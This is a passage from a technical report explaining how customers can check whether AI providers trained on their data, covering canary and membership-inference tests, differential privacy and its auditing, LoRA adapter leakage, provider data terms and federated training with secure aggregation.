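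Another problem in copyright disputes is that a developer can paraphrase its data before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that membership inference is too brittle to stand alone as evidence.

### Testing a live service

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a customer planted canaries in a commercial service and then looked for them in a later model. The closest published work is a simulation by Chen and colleagues at Google. They studied reinforcement learning, a stage of training that adjusts a model toward answers people rated highly. Random strings planted in documents were nearly useless for detection, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

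Chen and colleagues therefore tried to plant a habit in the model. The tester uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks for answers that include an odd pattern, such as a made-up signature in capitals, and gives better ratings when the marker and the pattern appear together. If the provider trains on the documents as well as the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the marker is present. Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two tasks, half of them with the documents and half without. When the planted examples made up 1% of the training data, the test detected 67% of the models trained with the documents on one task and 60% on the other, at a false positive rate of 10%. It found no signal when the share fell below 0.1%. Datasets for this stage can be as small as 31,000 examples, so 1% may mean only a few hundred planted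 conversations, as long as the provider doesn't filter them out.

If half of all providers broke their promise, 87% of the accusations from this test would be right, but only 43% would be if one in ten did. Chen and colleagues also set the threshold using the models trained without documents, which a customer of a real service does not have. The missing counterfactual is therefore a problem again, because the marker and pattern were not drawn at random from a large set of alternatives.

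Limited access to token probabilities is a further obstacle. Chen and colleagues noted in April 2026 that OpenAI's and Google's interfaces could return them for some models. By November, *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) described the leading services as revealing little or no such data. Its method checks only whether a model predicts the right next word, with and without related text in front of it. The method separated datasets that open models had trained on from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. It failed on two Claude models because it relies on writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue, and in 93% of cases Claude replied as an assistant instead. Some providers have since stopped letting users write the beginning of an answer on newer models. On three models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, datasets that the researchers expected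 to detect scored about the same as texts from 2026.

A positive result would show that the string reached the training data, but not how it got there. A customer that sends its requests through a relay could not tell whether the relay or the model provider had passed them on. A negative result would be even weaker evidence. At the error rates Chen and colleagues measured, it would reduce a 50% suspicion to about 27%. A real provider might also filter out random-looking strings, remove repeated ones before training, or have trained the current model before the customer planted anything.

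The canary's position within a training example matters too. Developers often mask the prompt during fine-tuning, so only the model's answer counts toward the loss. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses codes planted in made-up emails to show that masking the context controls what a model memorizes. Customers' documents are usually in the prompt, so a provider could train on a conversation about a contract while the canary in the contract left little or no trace.

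## Differential privacy and how a claim of it is checked

A customer's canary test can at best show that a provider trained on the customer's data. A provider can also train with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one customer's whole data, can change what a computation outputs. This limits how well any such test can work, no matter who runs it or how much computing power they have. The provider can publish the limit as a number without revealing the data. The number is calculated from the training procedure, so a customer needs to know what it covers and whether the procedure ran as described.

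### The definition and the training method

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Differential privacy compares how likely each result is with and without one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks, and let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

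Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero, adding or removing one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8. The δ is a small allowance for exceeding these limits. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so trainers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes this convention.

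The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, a private version of ordinary training. At each step the program draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that example changes with each weight. It then shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, adds up the results, and adds random noise:

update = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

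B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. With C = 1, the program divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.3 unchanged. So no example can change the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C for each weight, and the trainer chooses σ.

Each training step reveals a little more about the data, and a program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. In one image-classification run that Gomez and colleagues analyze, σ was 9.4 and each of 2,000 steps used about a third of the 50,000 training pictures. The total privacy loss was an ε of 8 with a δ of 0.00001.

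### What the limit means for a tester

Suppose someone tests whether a record x was in the training data. Let S be the set of models for which the test answers "yes". The probability that a model trained with x falls in S is the test's true positive rate, and the probability for a model trained without x is its false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) uses this inequality as the definition. The inequality holds for every possible test, including one by a tester who knows every other record in the dataset.

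If δ is small enough to ignore, an ε of 1 limits a test with a 1% false positive rate to a true positive rate of at most 2.7%. An ε of 8 allows about 30% even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and sets no useful limit at 1%. The 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues detected without differential privacy is not directly comparable to these limits, because it is an average over ordinary documents for one test, while the guarantee covers the most exposed record and the best possible test.

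The limit also applies to what a tester can conclude. If the tester thought it 50% likely that x was used, then when ε is 1, a "yes" can raise that to at most 73% and a "no" can lower it to no less than 27%. When ε is 8, a "yes" can raise it to as much as 99.97%.

### Whose data the guarantee covers

The definition above protects one record, but a customer usually supplies many, and the guarantee weakens with each. Removing one record can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k records can change them by up to e^(kε). If ε is 1 per record, eight letters from the same insurer have a combined ε of 8. For a thousand letters, the guarantee gives no meaningful protection to the group or to a phrase that appears in all of them.

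A trainer can instead define D and D′ as differing by everything one customer supplied. The trainer must then limit each customer's total contribution before adding noise. This protects each customer's data as a whole, but it usually reduces accuracy more, because each customer is hidden among fewer others than a single record would be. The same choice arises when several organizations train a model together and want a guarantee for each participant.

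Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested what happens when the same personal detail appears in many records. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times, and trained four small models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then prompted each model with the text that came before a planted detail and checked whether it produced the detail. Without protection, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the details that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times.

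With DP-SGD at an ε of 5 per record, none of the four models produced any planted detail in 9,600 attempts across three training runs each. Ten random attempts per detail also failed. This result is better than the guarantee ensures, because the combined ε for 50 copies would be 250, which rules out nothing. The result therefore depends on the attacks that the researchers tried, and they note that more adaptive prompts or many more attempts might recover some details.

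Shortening the gradients without adding noise was less reliable. It delayed the leak in Llama, but Gemma 3 1B trained this way produced 83% of the details that appeared 50 times, up from 62% with ordinary training.

### Gaussian differential privacy

A single pair of ε and δ is a poor summary of the privacy DP-SGD provides. For the image classifier with an ε of 8, Gomez and colleagues calculate that no test with a false positive rate of 10% could have a true positive rate above 61%. From the published pair alone, the limit would be above 99.9%. Pairs with different δ are also hard to compare. An ε of 8 with a δ of one in a billion is more private than an ε of 6 with a δ of one in 100,000.

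They recommend reporting μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP), instead. Imagine drawing one number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 if the record was absent from training and at μ if it was present. A procedure is μ-GDP if working out from the model whether the record was used is at least as hard as working out from that one number which curve it came from. In a formula,

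TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For a false positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33. If μ is 1, the sum is −1.33, and 9.2% of the curve lies below that point.

| μ | Equivalent ε when δ is 0.00001 | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 15% |
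| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 5.6% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 14% | 37% | 76% |

The image classifier has a μ of 1.57, so at a false positive rate of 0.01% the formula allows a true positive rate of about 1.6%. An ε of 8 on its own allows 30%. The conversion is valid only if the trainer calculated μ from the procedure, because a procedure with just one proven pair of ε and δ might have no finite μ.

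### Why the claim needs an audit, and how a trainer runs one

Nobody can determine ε by inspecting a finished model, because ε describes the procedure that produced the model. If a programming error left out part of the noise, the weights would look no different. Published values of ε also rest on assumptions that the training did not always meet. The usual calculation assumes that the program picks each example for a batch independently at random, but many trainers shuffle the data and work through it in order. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, applied the usual calculation to shuffled data, called this common practice, and cited work showing that it can understate the privacy loss. They also left out the loss from trying many training settings on the private data.

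The purpose of a privacy audit, according to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), is to investigate how closely an implementation keeps to its theoretical guarantee. The auditor rearranges the tester's inequality. If a test on planted records has a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, ε must be at least

ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The proof gives an upper limit on ε and the audit gives a lower one. If the measured lower limit is above the proved upper limit, the proof or the software is wrong.

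Early audits trained the model repeatedly, with and without one canary. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes well over 100 training runs, which is too expensive for a large language model. Steinke and colleagues (2023) developed an audit that needs only one run. The trainer prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses which ones were included and may skip the unclear cases. Under differential privacy with negligible δ, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% when ε is 1.

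Suppose the claimed ε is 1 and the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. If the claim were true, the chance of doing that well would be less than one in 1,000, so the claim is almost certainly false. The lowest ε that fits the result at 95% confidence is about 1.6.

Measured values of ε are usually far below the proved ones. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited image classifiers with a proved ε of 8, using 1,000 canaries in one run and looking only at the final model. Their best canaries, which a program had adjusted pixel by pixel to be easy to memorize, gave values between about 0.4 and 1.5. For digit classifiers trained in the same way, the measured value was 0.02 with randomly chosen training pictures as canaries and 0.67 with the optimized ones.

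A low measurement may mean only that the canaries were weak. Dagréou and colleagues point out that canaries in the same run can also interfere with one another, which weakens the audit further. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest published audits come within about 30% of the proved limit, so the proofs cannot be very loose in the worst case. Some of these audits assume that the auditor can set a canary's gradient directly, which no outside customer could do.

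Modi and colleagues also added a step to DP-SGD that discards examples that look like outliers. They proved that the step leaves the upper limit on ε unchanged, but existing audits of the resulting models measured an ε close to zero. They leave open whether these models are more private than the theory predicts or whether the audits miss something. A trainer who reported the audit result without the proved limit would give customers weak evidence of privacy.

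### Better canaries for language models

A canary should be unusual enough to leave a trace, but a model may fail to learn one that is pure noise. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. They asked for plausible internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, the model wrote an ordinary message about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, the text began normally but became incoherent within a few sentences. The method uses no private data, so an auditor can read and repeat the canaries freely.

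The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on about 466,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For each type of canary they made 6,000, put 3,000 into the training data and kept 3,000 out. A canary's score was how much more probable its first 60 tokens had become during fine-tuning. From the scores they estimated

μ = the largest value of |Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)| over the thresholds tried

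A small correction keeps the estimate finite, so perfect separation of the two groups gives 7.17. Canaries written at the highest temperatures reached that value, while sequences of random tokens scored lower unless they appeared 30 times. When the researchers instead gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten, canaries written at moderate temperatures were the easiest to recover.

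They also audited synthetic data, which organizations sometimes release in place of a model or the original records. The fine-tuned model wrote 100,000 new emails. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on these, and then tested whether that second model gave higher probability to the original canaries:

| Type of canary | Copies in the training data | Estimated μ | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
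| Written at temperature 2.0 | 10 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Real emails held out from training | 10 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 0.61 | 2.4% |
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.8% |
| Written at temperature 2.0 | 3 | 0.36 | 2.4% |

An earlier method, which only counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic text, detected 1.5% of the canaries in the first row. The second model does better because it picks up faint shifts spread over thousands of emails. Synthetic text can therefore leak membership without repeating any original passage, although it leaked much less than the model itself, and with three copies little of the signal remained.

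These models had no differential privacy, so the μ values measure memorization and do not test a guarantee. In a smaller experiment, Mitchell and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B using DP-SGD with very little noise, so that it predicted new emails as well as an ordinary model. The proved μ was at least several hundred, which is no protection. The researchers' threshold for concern was a measured μ of 1.35, which corresponds to catching 75% of the canaries at a 25% false positive rate. Only the canaries written by a language model exceeded it, so an audit with any of the older types of canary would have missed the problem.

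### The same ε, different leakage

Models trained with the same, correctly calculated ε can still differ widely in how much they leak about their training data. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 repeatedly on the same made-up author profiles, keeping ε fixed but varying the batch size, learning rate and number of steps. They kept only the models that had learned the task well and asked each one what genre a given author writes in. At an ε of 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly more than 80% of the time, while others revealed little. The spread grew with ε, dataset size and, in a separate experiment on emails, model size. Models trained at higher learning rates leaked more.

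The unit of protection may be part of the explanation. The researchers had enlarged the dataset with paraphrases, so the same fact appeared in several records, and a per-record guarantee does not cover a fact repeated across records. A standard audit did not detect the difference either, since the audited ε and the measured memorization had a rank correlation of −0.13, close to none. Hu and colleagues conclude that ε cannot serve as a certificate. If a regulator tested one model, found it safe and approved its ε, another model with the same or a lower ε could still reveal more.

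The kind of data matters as well. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared four ways of adapting a pretrained model privately. The table gives the average AUC of their strongest membership test, which uses one reference model trained in the same way on other records from the same source:

| Fine-tuning data | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
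|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Unlike the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Data that resembled the pretraining data leaked more, even if those particular records had not been used in pretraining. LoRA, a method of training adapters, was usually among the less exposed, averaging 0.71 on similar data and 0.64 on dissimilar data at an ε of 8. A tester who had only the public pretrained model for comparison did little better than chance, averaging 0.55 and 0.51.

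The last column of the table should be read with caution. With a negligible δ, an ε of 0.1 limits the AUC of any fair test to about 0.525, but the AUC for full fine-tuning on similar data averaged 0.75. Some of the measured signal must therefore come from something other than the leakage that ε permits, such as the way the researchers divided the records or a fault in the private training. The benchmark is better evidence of which settings are riskier than of how much information leaks at an ε of 0.1.

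### The price in accuracy

Noise that hides one record also hides some of what the model should learn. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, private training at an ε of 5 reduced accuracy on every task. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

| Model | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
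| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma's accuracy fell to about what random guessing among three answers would give. The researchers used the same learning rate and number of training passes with and without privacy to isolate the effect of privacy, so tuning those settings for private training might reduce the drop in accuracy.

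Pretraining on public data considerably reduces the accuracy lost to differential privacy. For classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 images, Gomez and colleagues list an accuracy of 56.8% at an ε of 1 and 81.4% at an ε of 8. Public pretraining raised these figures to 94.7% and 96.7%. The best classifiers without privacy exceed 99%, according to Modi and colleagues. With public pretraining, however, the privacy guarantee covers only the private fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data.

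Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, and *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained this way. Tests found no memorized training text, but the model was less useful than comparable models trained without differential privacy. The guarantee covers individual sequences of text, so an organization whose documents fill many sequences does not get comparable protection.

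### What a published ε tells a customer

Suppose a provider tells the law firm that it fine-tuned a model with an ε of 2 per record and a δ of 0.00001. From these figures alone, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect that a given contract was in the training data at most 7.4% of the time. If the provider also reports a μ of 0.5, the limit falls to 3.4%. This is strong protection for a letter the firm wrote once, but the firm's 3,000 contracts have almost no protection as a group. The guarantee would therefore not prevent someone from learning that the firm was a customer or recovering a clause used in every contract.

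The firm should therefore ask what counts as one record, which stages of training the figure covers, and whether the calculation matches how the program drew its batches. It should also ask for the audit result and the type of canary used, because an audit with real emails or random tokens would be less reassuring than one with canaries designed to be memorized. Like a membership score, the figure does not cover logs or prompt caches.

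An ε does not show that the provider kept the firm's documents out of training. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about its training data. It also makes the firm's own canary test less informative, because a single planted string barely changes a model trained with a small ε. If the firm's contract forbids training on its documents, a negative canary test on such a model is weak evidence that the provider complied.

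## Fine-tuning on customers' data and private adapters

A vendor that wants to improve its product with customers' documents can fine-tune one shared model on all of them, or train a separate adapter for each customer and leave the shared weights unchanged. The choice determines who could see a document memorized during training.

### One pooled model or one adapter per customer

Suppose the vendor of the contract-review software has 40 law firms as customers. In pooled fine-tuning, it trains one model on all 40 firms' contracts, and lawyers at every firm use that model. Anything the model memorizes from one firm's contracts can then appear in an answer to another, even if all the software works as designed. Noor and colleagues found that repeated details are the most exposed, and a client's name or a standard fee can easily appear many times in one firm's contracts.

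With private adapters, the vendor trains a separate adapter on each firm's contracts and uses it only for that firm's requests. The shared weights do not change, so one firm's contracts do not affect the model that other firms use. The contracts can leak to another customer only through a fault or theft. Within the firm, however, everyone who can use the adapter, including lawyers the firm has barred from a particular case, can also access what it memorized.

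| | Pooled model | Private adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What learns from a firm's contracts | Weights that all customers use | That firm's adapter |
| Who can reach the traces in normal use | Users at every customer | Users at the same firm |
| Who else could reach them | Anyone who obtains the weights | A customer who receives the wrong adapter, or anyone who obtains the adapter file |

In both arrangements the vendor or its hosting provider usually holds the training files and the trained weights.

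### How an adapter works

The most common way to train an adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, which are tables of numbers. As the model processes a text, it repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers x by one of these matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

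W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The server computes Wx + B(Ax). Multiplying by A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and multiplying by B turns those eight into a correction to all 4,096 outputs. Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

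An adapter usually changes several matrices in each layer of a model. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and a rank-8 adapter for four such matrices in each layer has about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. The base model is 13 gigabytes, according to *Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

### Many adapters on one server

Because of this difference in size, a server can load the base weights once and keep many customers' adapters beside them. Each request specifies a customized model, and the server looks up the matching adapter and should check that the account may use it. Servers usually process several customers' requests as one batch, multiplying all the inputs by W together and then adding a separate correction B(Ax) to each. According to Gupta and colleagues, systems such as vLLM and Punica can do this even when the adapters have different ranks.

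If the server applied one firm's adapter to another firm's request, the second firm would receive an answer shaped by the first firm's contracts. The answer might contain the first firm's preferred wording or, more rarely, a passage the adapter had memorized. The second firm might not notice, because the reply would still be fluent and on topic, and the first firm would have no sign of the error. A single error would probably expose little, but a lasting one, such as a model name that points to the wrong adapter, would let the second firm query the first firm's adapter as often as it liked. The first firm is more likely to notice when its own requests run without its adapter, because the answers get worse.

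Some servers temporarily merge an adapter into the base weights to answer faster. Gupta and colleagues cite dLoRA, a system that switches between merged and separate adapters. If such a server failed to remove a merged adapter, the adapter would affect every customer's requests until someone corrected the fault.

A selection system can also limit the damage when a check fails. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, trained several adapters for the same organization. One can reveal private details from the fine-tuning data, while another was trained on a version with those details masked. A small program chooses an adapter based on a secret key at the start of the prompt. Requests with a missing or wrong key get the adapter trained on masked data. In tests on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the program always picked the right adapter. Someone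 who steals a valid key can still use the revealing adapter until the organization replaces the key. This design could also help the law firm keep barred lawyers away from a case.

### What an adapter reveals about its training records

Adapters are small, and some earlier research suggested that they retain little about individual records. Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LoRA-Leak* on three open models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B). They trained adapters for each model on news classification (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA), with 8,000 to 10,000 records per task. They then ran 15 membership tests on 512 training records and 512 unseen records from the same source.

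The table gives the best AUC for the Llama 2 adapters after three passes through the data:

| Fine-tuning data | Adapted model only | Adapted model and base model |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| OAsst | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| MedQA | 0.689 | 0.775 |

Comparing with the base model helps because the base model's loss on a record measures how easy the record was to predict before fine-tuning. The simplest test subtracts the record's loss in the adapted model from its loss in the base model. Suppose the loss on an unusual medical question falls from 3.0 to 2.4 and the loss on a routine one falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The routine question has the lower final loss, but the larger drop suggests that the unusual one was in the fine-tuning data. In most cases this comparison also improved the more elaborate tests.

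In Ran and colleagues' experiments on AG News, the base model was generally a better reference than a model trained on similar data, and it required no extra training. An adapter works only with its base model, so anyone who publishes an adapter normally names the base model.

Ran and colleagues call three passes a conservative setting because the models still predicted unseen records well. After ten passes, when the models had overfitted, the best AUC approached 1.0. A customer that trains an adapter for too long therefore makes it less useful and more revealing of its training data. The researchers measured success by AUC, which does not measure how many records a tester could identify at a low false positive rate.

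The tester in these experiments had the weights of both models, which customers of a hosted service do not have. Ran and colleagues did not test closed models, whose interfaces did not return the loss on a given text. The results therefore matter most for the provider, for a thief who copies the adapter file, and for organizations that publish adapters trained on confidential records. An adapter file needs much the same protection as the records it was trained on. If a vendor let its customers download a pooled model, each customer would have the access Ran and colleagues assumed, and the other customers' records would also be at risk.

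Private training reduced the leak the most. At an ε of 10 per record, the best AUC on any of the three tasks was 0.54. But the loss on unseen medical questions rose from 0.950 to 1.090, and training took between 7 and 31 times as long. Ran and colleagues considered this impractical. Dropout, which takes less computation, switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the best AUC by as much as 0.154, and the models performed almost as well. Leaving out two of the places in the network where LoRA normally adds weights reduced the AUC on medical questions from 0.775 to 0.654, but performance on that task worsened somewhat. Unlike private training, neither of these defenses sets a limit on what a better test could find.

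### When the adapter and the data have different owners

A provider may want to train its own adapter on a hospital's records. The hospital does not want to reveal the records, and the provider does not want to reveal the adapter, which contains its know-how. Several published protocols hide the records but return some intermediate results to the data owner at each training step. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the data owner could use these results to build its own copy of the adapter.

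The attacks targeted three protocols. SAP returns hidden representations, the lists of numbers a model computes partway through its work. PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning return only logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible answer. The experiments used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on short classification tasks such as judging whether a movie review is positive (SST-2). The data owner had 16 labeled examples per category.

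Xie and colleagues measured how often the copy and the provider's adapter gave the same answer. Two good classifiers agree on most reviews even if neither was copied from the other, so the researchers also trained a comparison model on the data owner's examples alone. The table shows agreement with the provider's adapter when the data owner used the results of a single training step. For the last column, the data owner also ran public sentences through the protocol to collect more results.

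| Task | Comparison model | Copy from SAP | Copy from PrivTuner | Copy from PrivTuner, with public sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| AG News (news topics) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

The 99.2% for SAP is less dramatic beside the 90.6% that the data owner could reach without the protocol. The gain is still large, since disagreement between the two models fell from 9.4% to 0.8% of reviews. Logits alone revealed much less. On RTE, the copy made from PrivTuner's ordinary logits agreed with the adapter less often than the comparison model did. SecP-Tuning leaked the least. Even with public sentences, the copy agreed on 94.3% of the movie reviews, against 88.1% for its comparison model. The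 protocols' security proofs still hold because they allow the data owner to see these values, but such proofs don't guarantee that the adapter stays secret.

VeilTune, the researchers' own protocol, gives the finished adapter only to the provider and returns nothing to the data owner. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which each side holds a random-looking share of every number and the two compute on the shares together. Its accuracy on the movie reviews was 86.4%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training. Training on 32 short examples took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and 27.7 hours on a slower long-distance connection, and each side exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data. The guarantee depends on both sides following the protocol and on a third party, which supplies random numbers in advance, colluding with neither.

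The provider still has an adapter trained on the hospital's records. Xie and colleagues exclude attacks that need only this finished adapter, but Ran and colleagues' tests need only the adapter and the public base model. VeilTune hides the records during training, but the hospital would need another protection, such as differential privacy, to limit what the adapter reveals afterward.

### Keeping the adapter on the customer's side

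A customer that owns the data and the adapter may want to hide them from the company that runs the base model. On an ordinary shared server, the adapters run in the same process as the base model, so the operator can read them. In Symbiosis, a research system from IBM, the provider runs the large frozen layers for everyone, while the customer's own computer runs the adapter and the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. Each time the customer's computer reaches a frozen layer, it sends its intermediate values to the provider and receives the result.

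These numbers can still give the adapter away, because the provider sees what goes into one frozen layer and what later goes into the next. Gupta and colleagues therefore have the customer add random noise n to the numbers x before sending them. The provider returns W(x + n) + b, where b is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to the layer. The customer has already had the provider compute Wn, so it can subtract this and recover the exact result:

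W(x + n) + b − Wn = Wx + b

This works because the frozen layers only multiply and add. The provider has seen the noise, since it computed Wn, so the customer prepares several noise values and varies them from layer to layer to make the noise hard to remove. Gupta and colleagues argue that even two values create too many combinations to guess across the hundreds of frozen layers in Llama 2 7B. This isn't a proof, because their count assumes the provider must guess the values for all the layers together. The number of combinations would matter much less if the provider could test its guesses for each layer separately.

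The split also slows the model down. In their tests with Llama 2 13B, a fine-tuning step took 25% longer with the smallest adapter and 70% longer with the largest, even with all the processors in one machine. A customer running its part in its own building would also have to wait for the network at every frozen layer. If generating a token took 200 exchanges, one after another, with a 40-millisecond round trip for each, the network would add eight seconds per token.

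### What providers promise, and what a customer can check

Most customers of a commercial model must rely on the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company does not train its models on inputs or outputs from its business products or its API (the interface for software developers) unless the customer opts in to sharing them. This policy has applied to the API since March 1, 2023.

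OpenAI also promises that custom models "are yours alone to use and are not shared with anyone else". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI promises not to use them to train other models either. These promises protect the account holder. If that is the contract-review vendor, it could fine-tune one model on all 40 firms' contracts and serve it to all of them without OpenAI breaking its promises. The firms would have to rely on the vendor's terms for protection.

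OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and approved customers can arrange zero data retention. But according to OpenAI's documentation, that arrangement doesn't cover file uploads or fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI keeps this material until the customer deletes it, though a customer can set files to expire automatically. A law firm with zero retention might therefore have thousands of contracts stored at OpenAI because it once fine-tuned a model on them.

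Such files may soon outlast their purpose, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. It plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on January 14.

Other providers' terms can differ on each of these points. For example, Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial accounts does not determine how long a provider keeps a fine-tuning file or who may use the resulting model. A customer of Anthropic or Google should check its contract for specific answers to both questions, since a general promise not to train on business data covers neither.

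A customer can check some of this itself. At OpenAI, it can see whether it has opted in to data sharing, list and delete its files, and review its own organization's audit logs and usage figures. It can also use a second account to check that the service refuses requests for a model it fine-tuned in the first. This tests the permission check at that moment, but not whether the server picks the right adapter after a request has passed the check.

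An OpenAI customer cannot see whether a deleted file has been erased from every system, or whether its customized model has ever processed another customer's request. The customer may not know whether that model is an adapter on shared weights or a separate full copy, because the makers of closed models do not publish their fine-tuning methods, as Ran and colleagues note. For these questions, OpenAI offers outside audits of its security, including a SOC 2 examination, a standard review of a company's controls by an independent auditor.

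## Models trained jointly by several organizations

The 40 law firms could also improve a shared model without giving their contracts to the vendor. In federated training, each organization trains the model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the weights. Those changes and the finished model still contain traces of the firms' documents, and the firms cannot look at one another's data to check what went into the model.

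### How a round of training works

A central server usually coordinates the work. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, describe training as a series of rounds:

1. The server sends the current weights to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back an update, which lists how much its training changed each weight.
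4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the weights and starts the next round.

With K participants, whose updates are u₁ to u_K, the new weights are

new weights = old weights + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K) / K

If three firms' training changes one of the model's weights by +3, +6 and −3 thousandths, an equal average raises that weight in the joint model by 2 thousandths. Some systems instead give participants with more data more influence on the average.

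Participants compute their updates from their documents, although the updates don't contain the documents themselves. Pasquini and colleagues cite several studies in which someone who saw a single participant's update recovered a large amount of information about the data used to compute it. Participants in ordinary federated training must therefore trust whoever runs the server.

### Hiding each update in a sum

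The server needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives it the sum and hides the individual updates. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example, firms A and B might agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 70:

| Firm | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
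|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +50 +20 | 73 |
| B | 6 | −50 +70 | 26 |
| C | −3 | −20 −70 | −93 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

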